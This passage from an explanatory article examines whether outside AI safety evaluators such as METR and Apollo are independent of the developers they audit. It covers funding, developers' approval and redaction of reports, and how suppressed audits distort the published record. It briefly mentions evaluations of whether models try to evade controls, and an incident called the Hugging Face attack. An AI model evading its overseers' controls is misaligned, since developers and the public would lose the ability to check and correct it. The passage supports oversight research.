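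Anthropic justifies paying Accenture directly by saying the work is urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which could pay for far more testing than most nonprofits can afford. A developer that contributes to a common fund still pays for audits, but it can't punish an auditor by withholding the fee.

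METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it model access and free usage. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contracting, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

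An unpaid evaluator can still lack control over its report. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol had to be reviewed and approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

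Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was generally true. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wants only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

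The companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. The difficulty is that a classifier's design can be both a trade secret and the reason the classifier fails. If a developer can also block whole reports, readers will get a distorted picture. Let b be the share of audits that find a serious flaw and s the share of those that the developer suppresses. The share of published audits that report a serious flaw is then

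b(1 − s) / (1 − bs)

If 40% of audits find a flaw and the developer blocks three quarters of those reports, only 14% of the published reports will mention one. Listing every audit publicly before it begins would at least show readers how many reports are missing.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets it ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) points out, outsiders may still lack the evidence needed to check Apollo's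 reasoning.

Agreeing on a scope in advance lets the developer prepare the right data and helps a team with six weeks choose a question it can answer in that time. But a scope based on what the company already knows can leave out the place where safeguards are missing, as Anthropic's February risk report left out its contractor platforms. An agreement could reserve some of the time for whatever the evaluators consider most important. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities within the one training run.

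Even evaluators who control their own conclusions have to consider whether developers will invite outside evaluators again. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. They also acknowledged that, when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents.
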